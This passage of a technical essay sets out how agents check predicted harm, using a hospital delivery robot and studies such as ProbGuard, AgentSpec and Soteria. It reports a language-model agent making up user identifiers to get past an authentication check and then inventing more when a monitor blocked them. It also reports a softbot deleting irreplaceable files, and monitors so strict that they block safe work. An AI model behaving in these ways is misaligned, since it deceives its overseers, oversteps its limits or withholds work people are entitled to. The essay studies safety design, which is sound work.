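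The delivery robot's case is more like the doctor's, because the hospital has given it the job of bringing the medicine. If it waits and the dose is late, the delay counts as harm. But its duty covers only the deliveries it has accepted. Otherwise, stopping to recharge would count as harming every patient in the building. *AgentDoG* (2026), a safety framework for AI agents, lists inaction and missed opportunities as harms, but puts them in a separate category from physical injury.

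Even an agent with a duty may do no harm by neglecting it. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an officer fails to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier. Richens and colleagues say the officer did no harm, because the soldier would have died either way. They argue that Beckers and colleagues' definition wrongly finds harm here, because it can hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired. Similarly, a robot does no harm by waiting if a locked ward door would have made the medicine late anyway.

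### Three tests for a veto

The robot's designers score harms from 0 to 10. A collision at normal speed scores 8, a late dose 5 and a slow bump 2. Death would score 10. (Winfield's robots use only the scores 0, 4 and 10.) The designers can base a veto on these scores in several ways.

The strictest test rules out any action that could cause harm. R1 might cause a collision, and R2 might cause a bump. R3 fails because someone might step out of a doorway in the service corridor, and R4 fails because it might make the dose late. The robot has no rule left, and staying in the pharmacy also fails because it might make the dose late. Designers could ignore any harm that the robot's model does not predict, but then a cruder model would permit more actions.

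The delivery robot uses expected harm instead. It multiplies each outcome's probability by its severity, adds the results and vetoes the action if the total exceeds 0.1. If an action has only one possible harm, these are the highest probabilities that pass:

| Outcome | Severity | Highest probability allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Collision at normal speed | 8 | 1 in 80 |
| Late dose | 5 | 1 in 50 |
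| Slow bump | 2 | 1 in 20 |

The robot can now act, but the first row is alarming. An action with a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone has an expected harm of 0.05, so the robot allows it, even though 200 such actions would kill one person on average. Yet the robot vetoes an action with a 6% chance of a slow bump, because its expected harm is 0.12.

This happens because the scale stops at 10, which makes a death only five times as bad as a slow bump. The designers could give death a much higher score, but then a tiny probability of death can determine the decision. Beckers and colleagues consider a car that can drive at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, or at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. They set the utility of death at −1,000,000 and the loss in utility from arriving later at 0.1. The expected harm is then about 0.5 at the limit and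 0.1 at the lower speed, so the car should slow down, although most people prefer to drive at the limit.

To match that preference, Beckers and colleagues let the calculation treat very small probabilities as zero. This may describe how drivers think, but it would be dangerous in a harm check because it would leave out the rare deaths that the higher score was meant to reveal.

Counting how often people are made worse off does not solve the problem either. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the harm rate, the proportion of people an action makes worse off, from the harm value, the expected loss. The potentially fatal action scores lower than the bump on both measures, with a harm rate of 0.5% against 6% and a harm value of 0.05 against 0.12.

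A third kind of test sets a separate probability limit for each level of severity. Suppose the limit is one in a million for death and one in ten for a slow bump:

| Risk from the action | Any possible harm | Expected harm above 0.1 | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 chance of death | Veto | Pass | Veto |
| 6% chance of a slow bump | Veto | Veto | Pass |
| 1 in 100 million chance of death | Veto | Pass | Pass |

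The separate limits give the most sensible results here, but the designers have to justify several numbers instead of one. They would also allow an action that carries many different risks, each just below its limit. A test based on expected harm could catch such an action because it adds the risks together, so a real hospital would do better to use both tests.

The designers also need to say what period a limit covers. At 100 trips a day, a one in a million chance of death per trip adds up to nearly 4% a year. Averaging over many cases can also hide danger. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that narrows the options for a human expert, and counts harm when the expert gets a case wrong but would have been right without the software. The software keeps average harm below a limit set by the user. If the delivery robot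 used an average like this, it could take one very dangerous trip and stay within the limit because a thousand others were safe.

### Consent and who counts as a person

People can accept some risks for themselves, so the right default utility, the baseline for measuring harm, may depend on what they want. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take medication, which keeps her stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which either restores her to 1 or, with probability *p*, kills her (a utility of 0). If she regards anything less than full health as unacceptable, her default is 1. The expected harm is 0.5 for the medication and *p* for the surgery, so surgery is less harmful whenever *p* is below 0.5. If she has grown used to living with the medication, her default is 0.5. The medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5*p*, so medication is less harmful however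 small the surgical risk.

When a person consents to a risk, it would be safer for the robot to keep counting the outcome as harm and lift its veto only for the risk she accepted. The alternative is to lower her default, so that the outcome no longer counts as harm. For example, a patient who is learning to walk again might ask the robot to move beside her, knowing that it may bump her slowly. She has accepted a harm of severity 2 to herself, but not a collision of severity 8, and she cannot accept either on behalf of the visitor behind her. She can also change her mind, which is easier for the robot to respect if it still counts the bump as harm.

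Patients, staff, visitors and babies in a hospital all count as people, whether or not they can consent. The practical difficulty for the robot is recognising them. If it is certain to hit a bundle of blankets at normal speed, and the bundle has probability *q* of being a person, the expected harm is 8*q*. This exceeds the threshold of 0.1 when *q* is above 1.25%, so the robot should stop even though many such bundles will turn out to be laundry.

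The system also has to decide whether to add up the harm to different people. If 20 people in the corridor each face a 0.1% chance of a collision, the expected harm is 0.008 per person but 0.16 in total. A limit on the total would rule out a trip that a limit per person would allow. But the total doesn't show how the risk is shared. Beckers and colleagues suggest a penalty when the average harm to an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by more than a set amount. In a hospital corridor, that group could well be people who move too slowly to avoid a collision.

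## Predicting what an action will do

The delivery robot's designers set the severity of each harm in advance, but its probability depends on what is happening in the corridor, so the robot has to predict it. The predictions for its four rules are:

| Rule | Possible harm | Severity | Probability | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: main corridor, normal speed | Collision | 8 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
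| R2: main corridor, slowly | Slow bump | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| R3: service corridor | Late dose | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| R4: wait and call staff | Late dose | 5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

R1 and R4 are well above the threshold of 0.1, so a moderate error in their probabilities would not bring them below it. R2 and R3 are much closer to each other, and R3 would be the safer rule if the chance of a slow bump were above 0.025.

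Programmers can write down each action's effects in advance, or the robot can simulate the action or use records of what happened before. Only some of these methods produce probabilities like the ones in the table.

### Effects written down in advance

In the simplest method, programmers list what each action does, and a program uses logic to chain the entries together. Kowalski's agent does this when it reasons forwards from a candidate action. *Modelling morality with prospective logic* (Pereira and Saptawijaya, 2009) applies the same idea to trolley problems. Prospective logic is their name for programs that look ahead to their own possible futures and choose among them.

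Their system, ACORDA, treats each available action as a hypothesis. It supposes that the agent performs the action and works out what follows. In one case, a man called Hank can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track, where John is standing. The program reasons as follows:

1. There is a side track, so Hank can throw the switch. He can also just watch, but he cannot do both.
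2. If he throws the switch, the trolley turns onto the side track.
3. If the trolley turns onto the side track and a human is standing there, one person dies and the five survive.
4. If he watches, the trolley goes straight on and the five die.

ACORDA then deletes any future that involves intentional killing, using a prohibition that ends in "false", like Kowalski's. It chooses the remaining future with the fewest deaths, so here it throws the switch. If the only way to stop the trolley is to drop a man in front of it, the prohibition rules out that option and the program does nothing. If a man and a rock are both within reach on a footbridge, it pushes the rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that these choices match the judgements most people make in experiments.

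The predictions depend entirely on the clauses, though. In Hank's case, the program concludes that one person dies if any human is on the side track. If a second man joined John, it would still count one death. If John walked away and left the side track empty, the program would find no outcome for throwing the switch, because the clause that describes the five being saved also requires a death on the side track. Another constraint rejects any action without a known outcome, so the program would let the five die even though throwing the switch would harm no one.

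Neither error occurs in the experiments, because Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each case. But a hospital robot's programmers cannot know exactly which case it will meet, so the robot could make either error, by failing to predict a harm or by refusing a harmless action.

ACORDA can also treat a statement as false when it cannot prove it. If a delivery robot reasoned this way and its sensors missed the patient, it would conclude that the corridor was empty and approve R1.

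These trolley programs treat every effect as certain, so throwing the switch always turns the trolley. Pereira and Saptawijaya (2016), in *Modeling morality using logic programming*, go on to consider uncertain actions. Vermaelen and Holvoet (2023), in *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming*, handle uncertainty without probabilities. They extend Tumato, a planner that works out in advance what a robot should do in every state it might reach. Each action has a nominal effect, which is the intended one, and may have alternative effects that could happen instead. The planner uses only nominal effects to find a route to the goal, but it tests all of them for safety:

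allowed(*a*, *s*) ⇔ every effect of action *a* in state *s* obeys the safety rules

Vermaelen and Holvoet's example is a factory robot that carries workpieces on a conveyor belt. The belt must be off whenever the robot is in the corridor, or a workpiece could fall off near someone. With ordinary if-then rules, the designers would have to identify every action that could break this requirement, and check again whenever they added an action. With the extended planner, they state the requirement once and the planner finds the dangerous actions.

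The planner also accounts for the order in which actions take effect. Suppose the robot is at a workstation with its belt running. If it tried to stop the belt and drive away at the same time, it might enter the corridor before the belt stopped. The planner therefore issues only the command to stop the belt.

For the delivery robot, the designers would list a collision as an alternative effect of R1, and the planner would reject R1 without needing the collision's probability of 0.20. But the planner would treat a 1% chance of harm the same as a 20% chance, so if the safety rules also covered slow bumps and late doses, it would reject all four of the robot's rules, as would any test that forbids every possible harm.

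Vermaelen and Holvoet encounter the same difficulty on a 25-cell grid where the outer cells are unsafe and the agent sometimes drifts off course. Many cells have no safe action, and the planner finds a complete plan only if the designers exclude those cells.

They deliberately leave out probabilities because unintended outcomes are too rare to estimate accurately. They recommend a Markov decision process, a standard planning method that uses probabilities, for designers who have accurate ones. For future work, they suggest weighting the safety rules by severity, which would at least let the planner choose a slow bump over a collision.

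### Simulating the action

A simulator can predict a collision that nobody listed, because it calculates where everyone will be from their positions and speeds. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) contrast this approach with robot ethics frameworks that verify logical statements. It is the basis of the consequence engine in Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller in a loop:

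1. A tracking system supplies the current positions and headings of the robot and anyone nearby.
2. The engine simulates one candidate action, along with the movements of the other people or robots.
3. An evaluator scores the outcome for each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. The engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other candidates.
5. A rule compares the scores and tells the controller which actions to prefer.

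The loop starts again with fresh positions every half second.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate it with a robot and a human who are both heading towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Score for robot | Score for human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
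| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

It chooses with an if-then rule:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, choose an action that is safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, choose the action with the least unsafe outcome for the human.

The human's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she were too far away for the robot to reach, all her scores would be 10, and the robot would protect itself.

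A check that vetoed every predicted collision would have blocked the only action that helps. To determine that a collision is an improvement, the robot also has to predict what would happen if it stood still. Likewise, a harm check that compares actions with a default has to predict the default's outcome.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One robot, A, had the engine, and another, H, stood in for the human. They marked out a virtual hole 60 cm square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres and set H, which could not detect the hole, driving straight towards it. In every run, A left its own route and intercepted H. H's collision avoidance made it turn away, and A then continued to its destination.

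A's simulator ran on a separate laptop, an external tracking system located both robots, and the programmers had already entered the hole's location. The trial therefore shows that a robot can act on simulated consequences in real time, but not that it can recognise a hazard or a person for itself.

In a third trial, Winfield and colleagues added a second "human", H2, at the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot, A, rescued one of the two in 16, both in 3 (9%) and neither in 14, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs, according to Winfield's count in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014).

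In the runs where A saved neither robot, it had enough time to save one. Winfield found from the videos that A sometimes dithered. It would start towards one robot, detect the other, change course, and arrive too late for both. In their slides *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute this to a lack of memory, because A decides afresh each time the engine runs. They add that always sticking to the first decision would be just as bad.

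The engine predicts that H will continue in a straight line at its current speed, which is never exactly true, and starting afresh in each loop corrects the error. To reduce the dithering, a robot could keep updating its predictions but change course only when another action was clearly better.

One run of a simulator gives only one outcome. To estimate the 0.20 probability for R1, the delivery robot would have to simulate the trip many times, varying the patient's walking speed or stopping place, and count the collisions. If 20 of 100 runs ended in a collision, the estimate would be 0.20. The estimate would still depend on how realistic the simulated patients were.

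### Learning probabilities from records

Records of earlier behaviour can supply probabilities without a simulated patient. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard* (originally called Pro2Guard), use such records to predict when an agent is likely to do something unsafe. They tested the system on self-driving software and on a simulated household robot controlled by a language model. The method does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it could also monitor a rule-based agent.

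One of their examples is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. Experts choose a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each possible combination of facts is a state.
2. The system counts how often the robot moved from one state to another in recorded runs. With the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, for example, the stove came on next in 31 of 184 cases, or about 17%.
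3. From these frequencies, it builds a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It then calculates the probability of staying safe from each state.
4. While the robot is working, the system intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

A harmful event may never have happened in the records, which doesn't make it impossible. Wang and colleagues' usual solution is to add one to the count of every transition that could happen:

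estimated probability = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + *k*)

*n* is the number of times the transition happened, *N* is the number of times the agent left the starting state, and *k* is the number of transitions possible from that state. Suppose the delivery robot has made 30 trips under R1 without a collision, and a trip can end only in a collision or a safe arrival. The estimated chance of a collision is 1/32, or about 0.03, and the expected harm is 0.25. The robot would keep vetoing R1 until it had 78 collision-free trips on record. Because the veto prevents it from making more trips under R1, someone else would have to supply the additional records.

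The household tests show how much useful work a cautious monitor can prevent. Wang and colleagues built each model from 30 recorded runs and tried different thresholds. The system either stopped the task or warned the agent about the risk and let it choose again:

| Intervention | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
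| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe behaviour but cut the completion rate from 59% to 10%. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add up to 100%, so the completed tasks were apparently the safe ones. If so, the strictest setting stopped more than four in five tasks that would have been completed safely. Warning the agent instead of stopping it preserved far more of its work but left over five times as much unsafe behaviour.

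The driving results show a similar trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. ProbGuard gave a warning before every violation in seven scenarios. With a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in a separate set of safe drives, but its average warning times ranged from 15.84 seconds to 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful. With a threshold of 0.7, the longest warning rose to 38.66 seconds, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

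Thirty runs are also too few to detect rare harms reliably. If R2 has a 0.02 chance of a bump on each trip, there is a 55% chance that 30 trips would include no bumps. For R3's late dose, the chance of seeing none in 30 runs is 74%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are far fewer than a formal guarantee requires. They calculate that in the driving tests, the system would need 185 to 1,016 runs for 95% confidence that its estimate was within 0.1 of the true value.

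Even that guarantee would be too weak for the delivery robot. An error of 0.1 could reduce R1's probability to 0.10, but the check would still veto R1 because its expected harm would be 0.8. The same error could raise R2's probability from 0.02 to 0.12 and its expected harm from 0.04 to 0.24, so the robot would veto a rule that was safe enough to use.

ProbGuard also predicts what will happen if the agent keeps behaving as it usually does, but a harm check has to compare specific actions. Designers could include the chosen rule in each state's description, so that "R1 with a person in the corridor" and "R2 with a person in the corridor" had separate probabilities. They would then need enough records of both. The records could also become outdated once the check was running, because people might walk differently around a robot that often slowed down. ProbGuard does not update its model during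 use, though Wang and colleagues list this as future work.

### Side effects that nobody modelled

All three methods can miss an effect that nobody included in the rules, the simulator or the records. Working out what an action changes without examining every fact about the world is a general difficulty that AI researchers call the frame problem.

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs describes a robot whose one moral rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that does not belong to its operator. The robot refuses a direct order to knock down someone else's red tower. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because it has no rule connecting forward movement with falling towers.

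The programmers can add that rule, but then they need others for a tower hidden behind another one or a tower that topples sideways into its neighbour, and still more if the robot learns to throw things. Briggs then uses an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett to show that adding every relevant rule creates a new problem. A robot that draws every possible conclusion can spend all its time on irrelevant ones, and trying to filter those out can also take all its time.

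Suppose the delivery robot takes R3 through a service corridor that a cleaner has just mopped. The robot's wheels carry water onto the ward, and a patient slips. The list of effects for R3 includes a late dose but no wet floor, and the simulator models people and walls but no water. Hospital records might contain earlier falls, but unless someone had connected them with the robot's trips, the estimate of R3's expected harm would stay at 0.05.

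More data would not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues point out that their statistical guarantees do not cover errors caused by a poor choice of facts. If no state includes whether the wheels are wet, the system can observe thousands of trips without learning that this matters.

ACORDA rejects actions without a known outcome, so it does not treat a complete lack of information as evidence of safety. This offers some protection, but it would not catch the wet floor, because R3 has a predicted outcome, although an incomplete one.

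### Uncertainty about people

A robot may have an accurate model of its own movements but no information about where a person is going. In *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017) studied this problem at the University of Bergen, using a simulation in which a robot and a human move around a grid of 15 by 15 tiles, some of which contain lava. The robot tries to block the human's path if she seems to be in danger. It has no information about her destination, only about which way she is facing and how close she is to the lava.

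The robot treats anyone within a certain distance of the lava as being in danger, because checking direction alone would miss a human who zigzags into the lava without ever facing it. In the main scenario, danger begins six tiles away and becomes high at four.

Alvarez and colleagues then moved the human's destination so that her route passed near the lava but never crossed it. The robot still tried to stop her. A shorter danger distance would have prevented some needless interventions, but it would also have given the robot less time to help someone in real danger. They suggest letting the robot watch the human for a while before it acts, but that also leaves it less time to help.

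The robot can also be right about a person's intentions and still make a wrong prediction, because people change their minds. A probability such as the 0.20 for R1 could include the chance that the patient stops to rest or turns back for her glasses. A single straight-line forecast leaves out that chance, so if she is currently walking out of the robot's path, a simulator that uses one predicts no collision and approves R1.

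People also react to robots. The rescue in Winfield and colleagues' experiment worked because H always turned aside when A came close. A patient with a walking frame might freeze instead, or step back into the robot's path. A simulator needs to model those reactions as well as her walking speed, and the designers would have to base the model on people like her.

### Looking far enough ahead

Prediction also has to finish before the situation changes. Winfield and colleagues' simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds in each half-second loop. They simulated 10 seconds for each action, which allowed about 30 actions per loop. H moved only 0.7 metres in those 10 seconds.

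A short forecast biases a robot toward doing nothing. If the delivery robot forecast only 10 seconds ahead, it might detect the collision under R1, but it would miss the harm from a late dose, which occurs many minutes later. R3 and R4 would both have a predicted harm of 0, so waiting would look safe.

Looking further ahead takes more computing. Suppose the robot has to simulate 40 seconds ahead for each of the four rules. The same simulator could run all four once in just over a quarter of a second, but one run per rule is not enough to estimate a probability. Running each rule 100 times would take about 27 seconds.

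Even then, the estimate for R2 would be too rough. If the true probability is 0.02, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 0.014, and an error of 0.005 is enough to change whether R2 or R3 looks safer. With 1,000 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.004, but the robot would need nearly four and a half minutes, and the patient would probably have left the corridor by then. If R2 and R3 are both acceptable, it makes more sense for the robot to stop calculating and take one.

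The designers can also do much of the computation in advance. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner took two to three seconds for a model with 32 states and 8 actions, and about 75 seconds for one with 2,688 states and 18 actions. After that, the robot only has to look up its current state. Wang and colleagues' system originally needed about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Storing the probabilities beforehand reduced this to 5–8 milliseconds for small models and less than 50 milliseconds for a model with 32 states.

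To use a stored answer, however, the robot has to match the situation to a state the designers defined in advance. If one of those states is "person in the main corridor", the robot will use the same collision probability for a porter who can step aside and a patient who cannot.

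## Blocking a rule and finding another way to the goal

R1 fails the delivery robot's check because its expected harm is 1.6 and the limit is 0.1. If the robot did nothing more, it would hurt nobody in the corridor, but a patient on the ward would still be waiting for medicine. After a veto, the agent must make the blocked action safe or replace it, without getting stuck in a loop or causing the same harm through a different action.

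### A constraint against new damage

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave an early method for blocking a harmful action and finding another way to the goal. Their main example is a "softbot", a software agent that carries out commands on a computer. A user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that have no backup.

Their remedy is a constraint called dont-disturb, which forbids the agent from making a given condition *C* false. For the softbot, *C* is "file *f* has a copy on tape, or file *f* still exists", so it may delete *f* only if *f* has a copy on tape.

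Let *W₀* describe the world before the plan starts and *Wⱼ* describe it after the *j*th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, for every step *j* and every substitution *θ*:

if *W₀* ⊨ *Cθ*, then *Wⱼ* ⊨ *Cθ*

The substitution *θ* replaces the variables in *C* with particular things, such as *f* with the file paper.tex. The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the statement on the right. So if the condition holds for paper.tex at the start, it must still hold after every action. A plan that broke it at step 2 and repaired it at step 5 would fail.

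The "if" limits the constraint to new violations. In one of Weld and Etzioni's examples, the condition is that all of Gore's files are protected from readers. If one file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent can leave it readable, but it must not expose any others.

This limit also keeps dont-disturb constraints from contradicting one another, because a plan that changes nothing satisfies all of them. Ordinary constraints can contradict one another, and no program can detect every such contradiction.

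The same feature leaves a gap when someone is already hurt. Suppose the delivery robot must not make "the patient is uninjured" false. If she sprained her wrist this morning, the condition was false before the robot set off, so the robot could injure her further without violating the constraint. The designers would need narrower conditions, such as "the robot has not struck the patient".

### Four ways to repair a plan

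Weld and Etzioni's planner checks each action for violations before adding it to the plan. It compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. The test returns "false" if the effect cannot break the constraint and "true" if it always does. Otherwise, it returns the conditions under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint is "*P* or *Q*" and the action makes *P* false, the test returns "not *Q*".

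For the command that deletes paper.tex, the test returns "paper.tex has no copy on tape". Whenever the result is anything other than "false", the planner has to use one of four repairs:

| Repair | What the planner does | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Accepts the action because its effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file still exists |
| Confront | If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, prevents those circumstances | Fails, because deletion always removes the file |
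| Evade | Makes sure that the effect will not break the constraint | Works if the softbot archives the file first |
| Refuse | Rejects the action and backtracks to find another | Works if the softbot can free the space in some other way |

The planner evades the violation by reasoning backwards. The file must have a copy on tape after the deletion, and deleting it does not create one, so the copy must exist beforehand. The planner therefore adds "copy paper.tex to tape" as a subgoal. The softbot can then free the disk space without losing the document.

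If none of the repairs leads to a safe plan, the softbot has to disobey its user, because dont-disturb constraints override direct orders.

### What the method costs and assumes

The test takes little computation. Its running time is proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of basic statements in the action's effects and *c* is the number in the constraint. With five statements in the effects and four in the constraint, the test would need about 20 comparisons. The planner runs it only when it considers adding an action.

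The search for an alternative is harder to bound. Refusing an action leaves fewer plans to explore, which may speed up planning, but the planner may also have to search much deeper, or may never halt. Evading can also lengthen the search, because the actions needed for each precaution must themselves pass the test. If the tape were full, the softbot might have to delete an old archive before making a new one.

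Weld and Etzioni considered scoring every plan with a utility function, but finding the best plan could mean examining all of them. Their planner instead stops at the first plan that achieves the goal and satisfies the constraints.

Its guarantee also depends on the strong assumptions that the planner has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions, and that each action happens in one indivisible step and has only the effects programmers have listed. A softbot on a single-user computer may come close to meeting these assumptions, but a robot in a hospital corridor cannot, because the patient moves by herself, the robot's sensors may miss her, and a collision is only a possible effect of R1.

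The delivery robot can still use the four repairs, but it has to replace the true-or-false test with a limit on expected harm and keep checking after it sets off. Weld and Etzioni offer their method as an illustration of the technical problems. They say the most important question they leave open is how to relax the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

Their constraints cover only what the agent itself does. They suggest an agent could also try to stop people from harming themselves, but expect users would find this extremely annoying. Such an agent might also refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

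### Damage that the agent can put right

Some changes are acceptable if the agent reverses them before it finishes. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and it can compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni use a weaker constraint, restore, for such cases:

if *W₀* ⊨ *Cθ*, then *Wₙ* ⊨ *Cθ* or *G* ⊨ ¬*Cθ*

Here *Wₙ* describes the world after the last action, *G* is the goal and ¬ means "not". The agent may break the condition along the way and leave it broken if the goal requires it. For example, if the user asks for an uncompressed file, the softbot doesn't have to compress it again. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb constraints, then the goal, then restore constraints.

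The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up goals and abandons any it cannot achieve. It must also test the clean-up actions, because wiping a kitchen counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. Since the first phase ignores tidiness, the planner may choose an action that leaves a permanent mess when another would have left none. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, where most actions were easy to reverse.

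A hospital robot could use `restore` for a door it opens on its way to the ward. Injuries belong under `dont-disturb`, because treating a patient's broken hip doesn't undo the harm. Water from the robot's wheels is less obvious, because the robot could clean it up later, but someone may slip first.

### A fallback procedure for rules

A production system has no planner to propose new actions, but its conflict set already contains some alternatives. Weld and Etzioni's repairs fit into a short procedure for a rule-based agent:

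1. Take the highest-priority rule instance (a rule with its matching facts) that serves the current goal and is not under a veto.
2. Predict the outcome. If it passes the harm check, carry out the action.
3. If it fails, veto the instance and record the predicted harm and the facts behind the prediction.
4. Look for a precaution that would remove the harm. If there is one, test the precaution and the action together, and carry them out if they pass.
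5. Otherwise, go back to step 1 and test the next rule.
6. If no rule is left, adopt a weaker goal and start again.
7. If no weaker goal is left, or time runs out, abort and report the recorded reasons.

The designers have to write the list of weaker goals in advance, and each one should preserve part of the original purpose. If the robot cannot deliver the medicine, it can still help the patient by making sure that a nurse knows where the medicine is. A carelessly defined goal might count arriving on the ward without the medicine as a success, even though this does not help the patient. Aborting can also harm someone, in which case the agent has to choose between harms.

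### Avoiding loops and deciding when to retry

The procedure ends because the agent tests each rule instance only once on the same facts and its goals can only get weaker. The designers also need to limit the precautions, for example by not allowing precautions that need further precautions. With *n* rule instances and at most *p* precautions for each, the agent makes at most *n*(1 + *p*) predictions. The delivery robot has four instances, so with at most one precaution for each, it makes at most eight predictions.

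A veto should remain in place until one of the facts behind it changes. A new message about a parcel at reception is no reason to reconsider R1. If the patient leaves the corridor, the robot should run the check again before it uses R1, because someone else may have come in.

The robot must observe that the corridor is clear before it treats the patient as gone. Losing sight of her isn't enough, since she may be behind a laundry cart. If she keeps stepping in and out of a doorway, R1 could alternate between passing and failing, and the robot could dither as Winfield's did between two rescues. Waiting until the corridor has been clear for a few seconds would reduce the dithering.

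Frequent retries also make an imperfect check more likely to let a harmful action through. If the check misses 5% of harmful actions and the agent submits ten harmful variants of the same plan, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. A fixed set of rules limits the number of variants, but an agent that can invent new actions has no such limit unless its designers impose one.

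Software agents controlled by large language models can invent new actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions in customer-service tasks. In most settings, though, the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When an agent could not get past an authentication check, it made up a user identifier. When the monitor blocked that, the agent made up another.

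Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty grade because it comes from one study of two models and nobody has replicated the figures. They conclude that after a violation, a system should generate a safe alternative as well as block the action. A rule-based agent with no record of its vetoes could be just as persistent.

However, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports tests in which blocking alone helped agents complete more tasks, because the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the tasks impossible to finish. Blocking therefore reduces success most when the harmful action was the agent's only way to reach the goal, and it can increase success when the action was a mistake.

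### Runtime rules that stop or replace an action

Designers can also write the response to a veto into the safety rule itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response to enforce. In the paper's example, if an agent is about to transfer money to someone who is not a family member, the rule makes the agent ask its user for approval.

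AgentSpec, which the researchers designed for agents based on language models, offers four responses:

- stop the task;
- ask the user whether to proceed;
- carry out an action that the designers chose in advance;
- report the violation to the language model and let it propose a correction.

The predefined action works like a fallback rule. For the delivery robot, the trigger could be "about to use R1", the condition "a person is in the main corridor" and the response "use R2". This would be fast, but the robot would still need to predict the outcome of R2, because the corridor might be too crowded even for a slow trip. AgentSpec tests for conditions that designers associate with harm but does not simulate what an action will do.

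Wang and colleagues tested the rules on household tasks in ten categories of hazard. With the rules in place, the agent carried out none of the dangerous instructions, compared with as many as 79% in a category without them. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto objects on a list of suitable ones, so it can water a houseplant but cannot empty a mug over a laptop.

The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, so the agent failed about one in thirteen of the safe tasks it would otherwise have completed. AgentSpec also intercepted over 90% of risky code in a programming agent and kept a self-driving system within traffic rules in all eight test scenarios. Checking the conditions took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the household and programming agents took roughly 10 to 25 seconds per run on average.

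The researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the rules work against hazards they had anticipated. OpenAI's o1 model wrote less reliable rules. Its household rules had a recall of 70.96%, missing nearly three in ten dangerous cases, and one rule banned all pouring.

The model's rule for preventing collisions while driving had a similar fault. It made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the handwritten rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. A sudden stop can itself cause a collision, so a response that only stops the agent needs to be checked for harm like any other action.

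He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, later compared AgentSpec with their own system on airline and retail customer-service tasks. With the Claude Opus 4.6 model, these were the shares of tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule:

| Safeguard | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 46.5% |
| AgentSpec | 56.0% | 37.7% |
| Soteria | 88.0% | 90.4% |

Soteria makes a plan with several branches and verifies it before the agent acts. If a monitor later blocks an action, the agent looks for another branch in the plan. Verification can also reject a plan whose steps are all permitted if one of them leads to a dead end. For example, the delivery robot could be permitted to go down the service corridor but reach a door it cannot open.

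He and colleagues report no rule violations under Soteria, but they measured violations against the same rules that the monitor enforces, which almost guarantees that result. The completion rates are better evidence that an agent benefits from having an alternative ready. The extra planning raised the cost of an airline task from about $0.32 without a safeguard to $0.80.

### Alternatives that keep the harmful result

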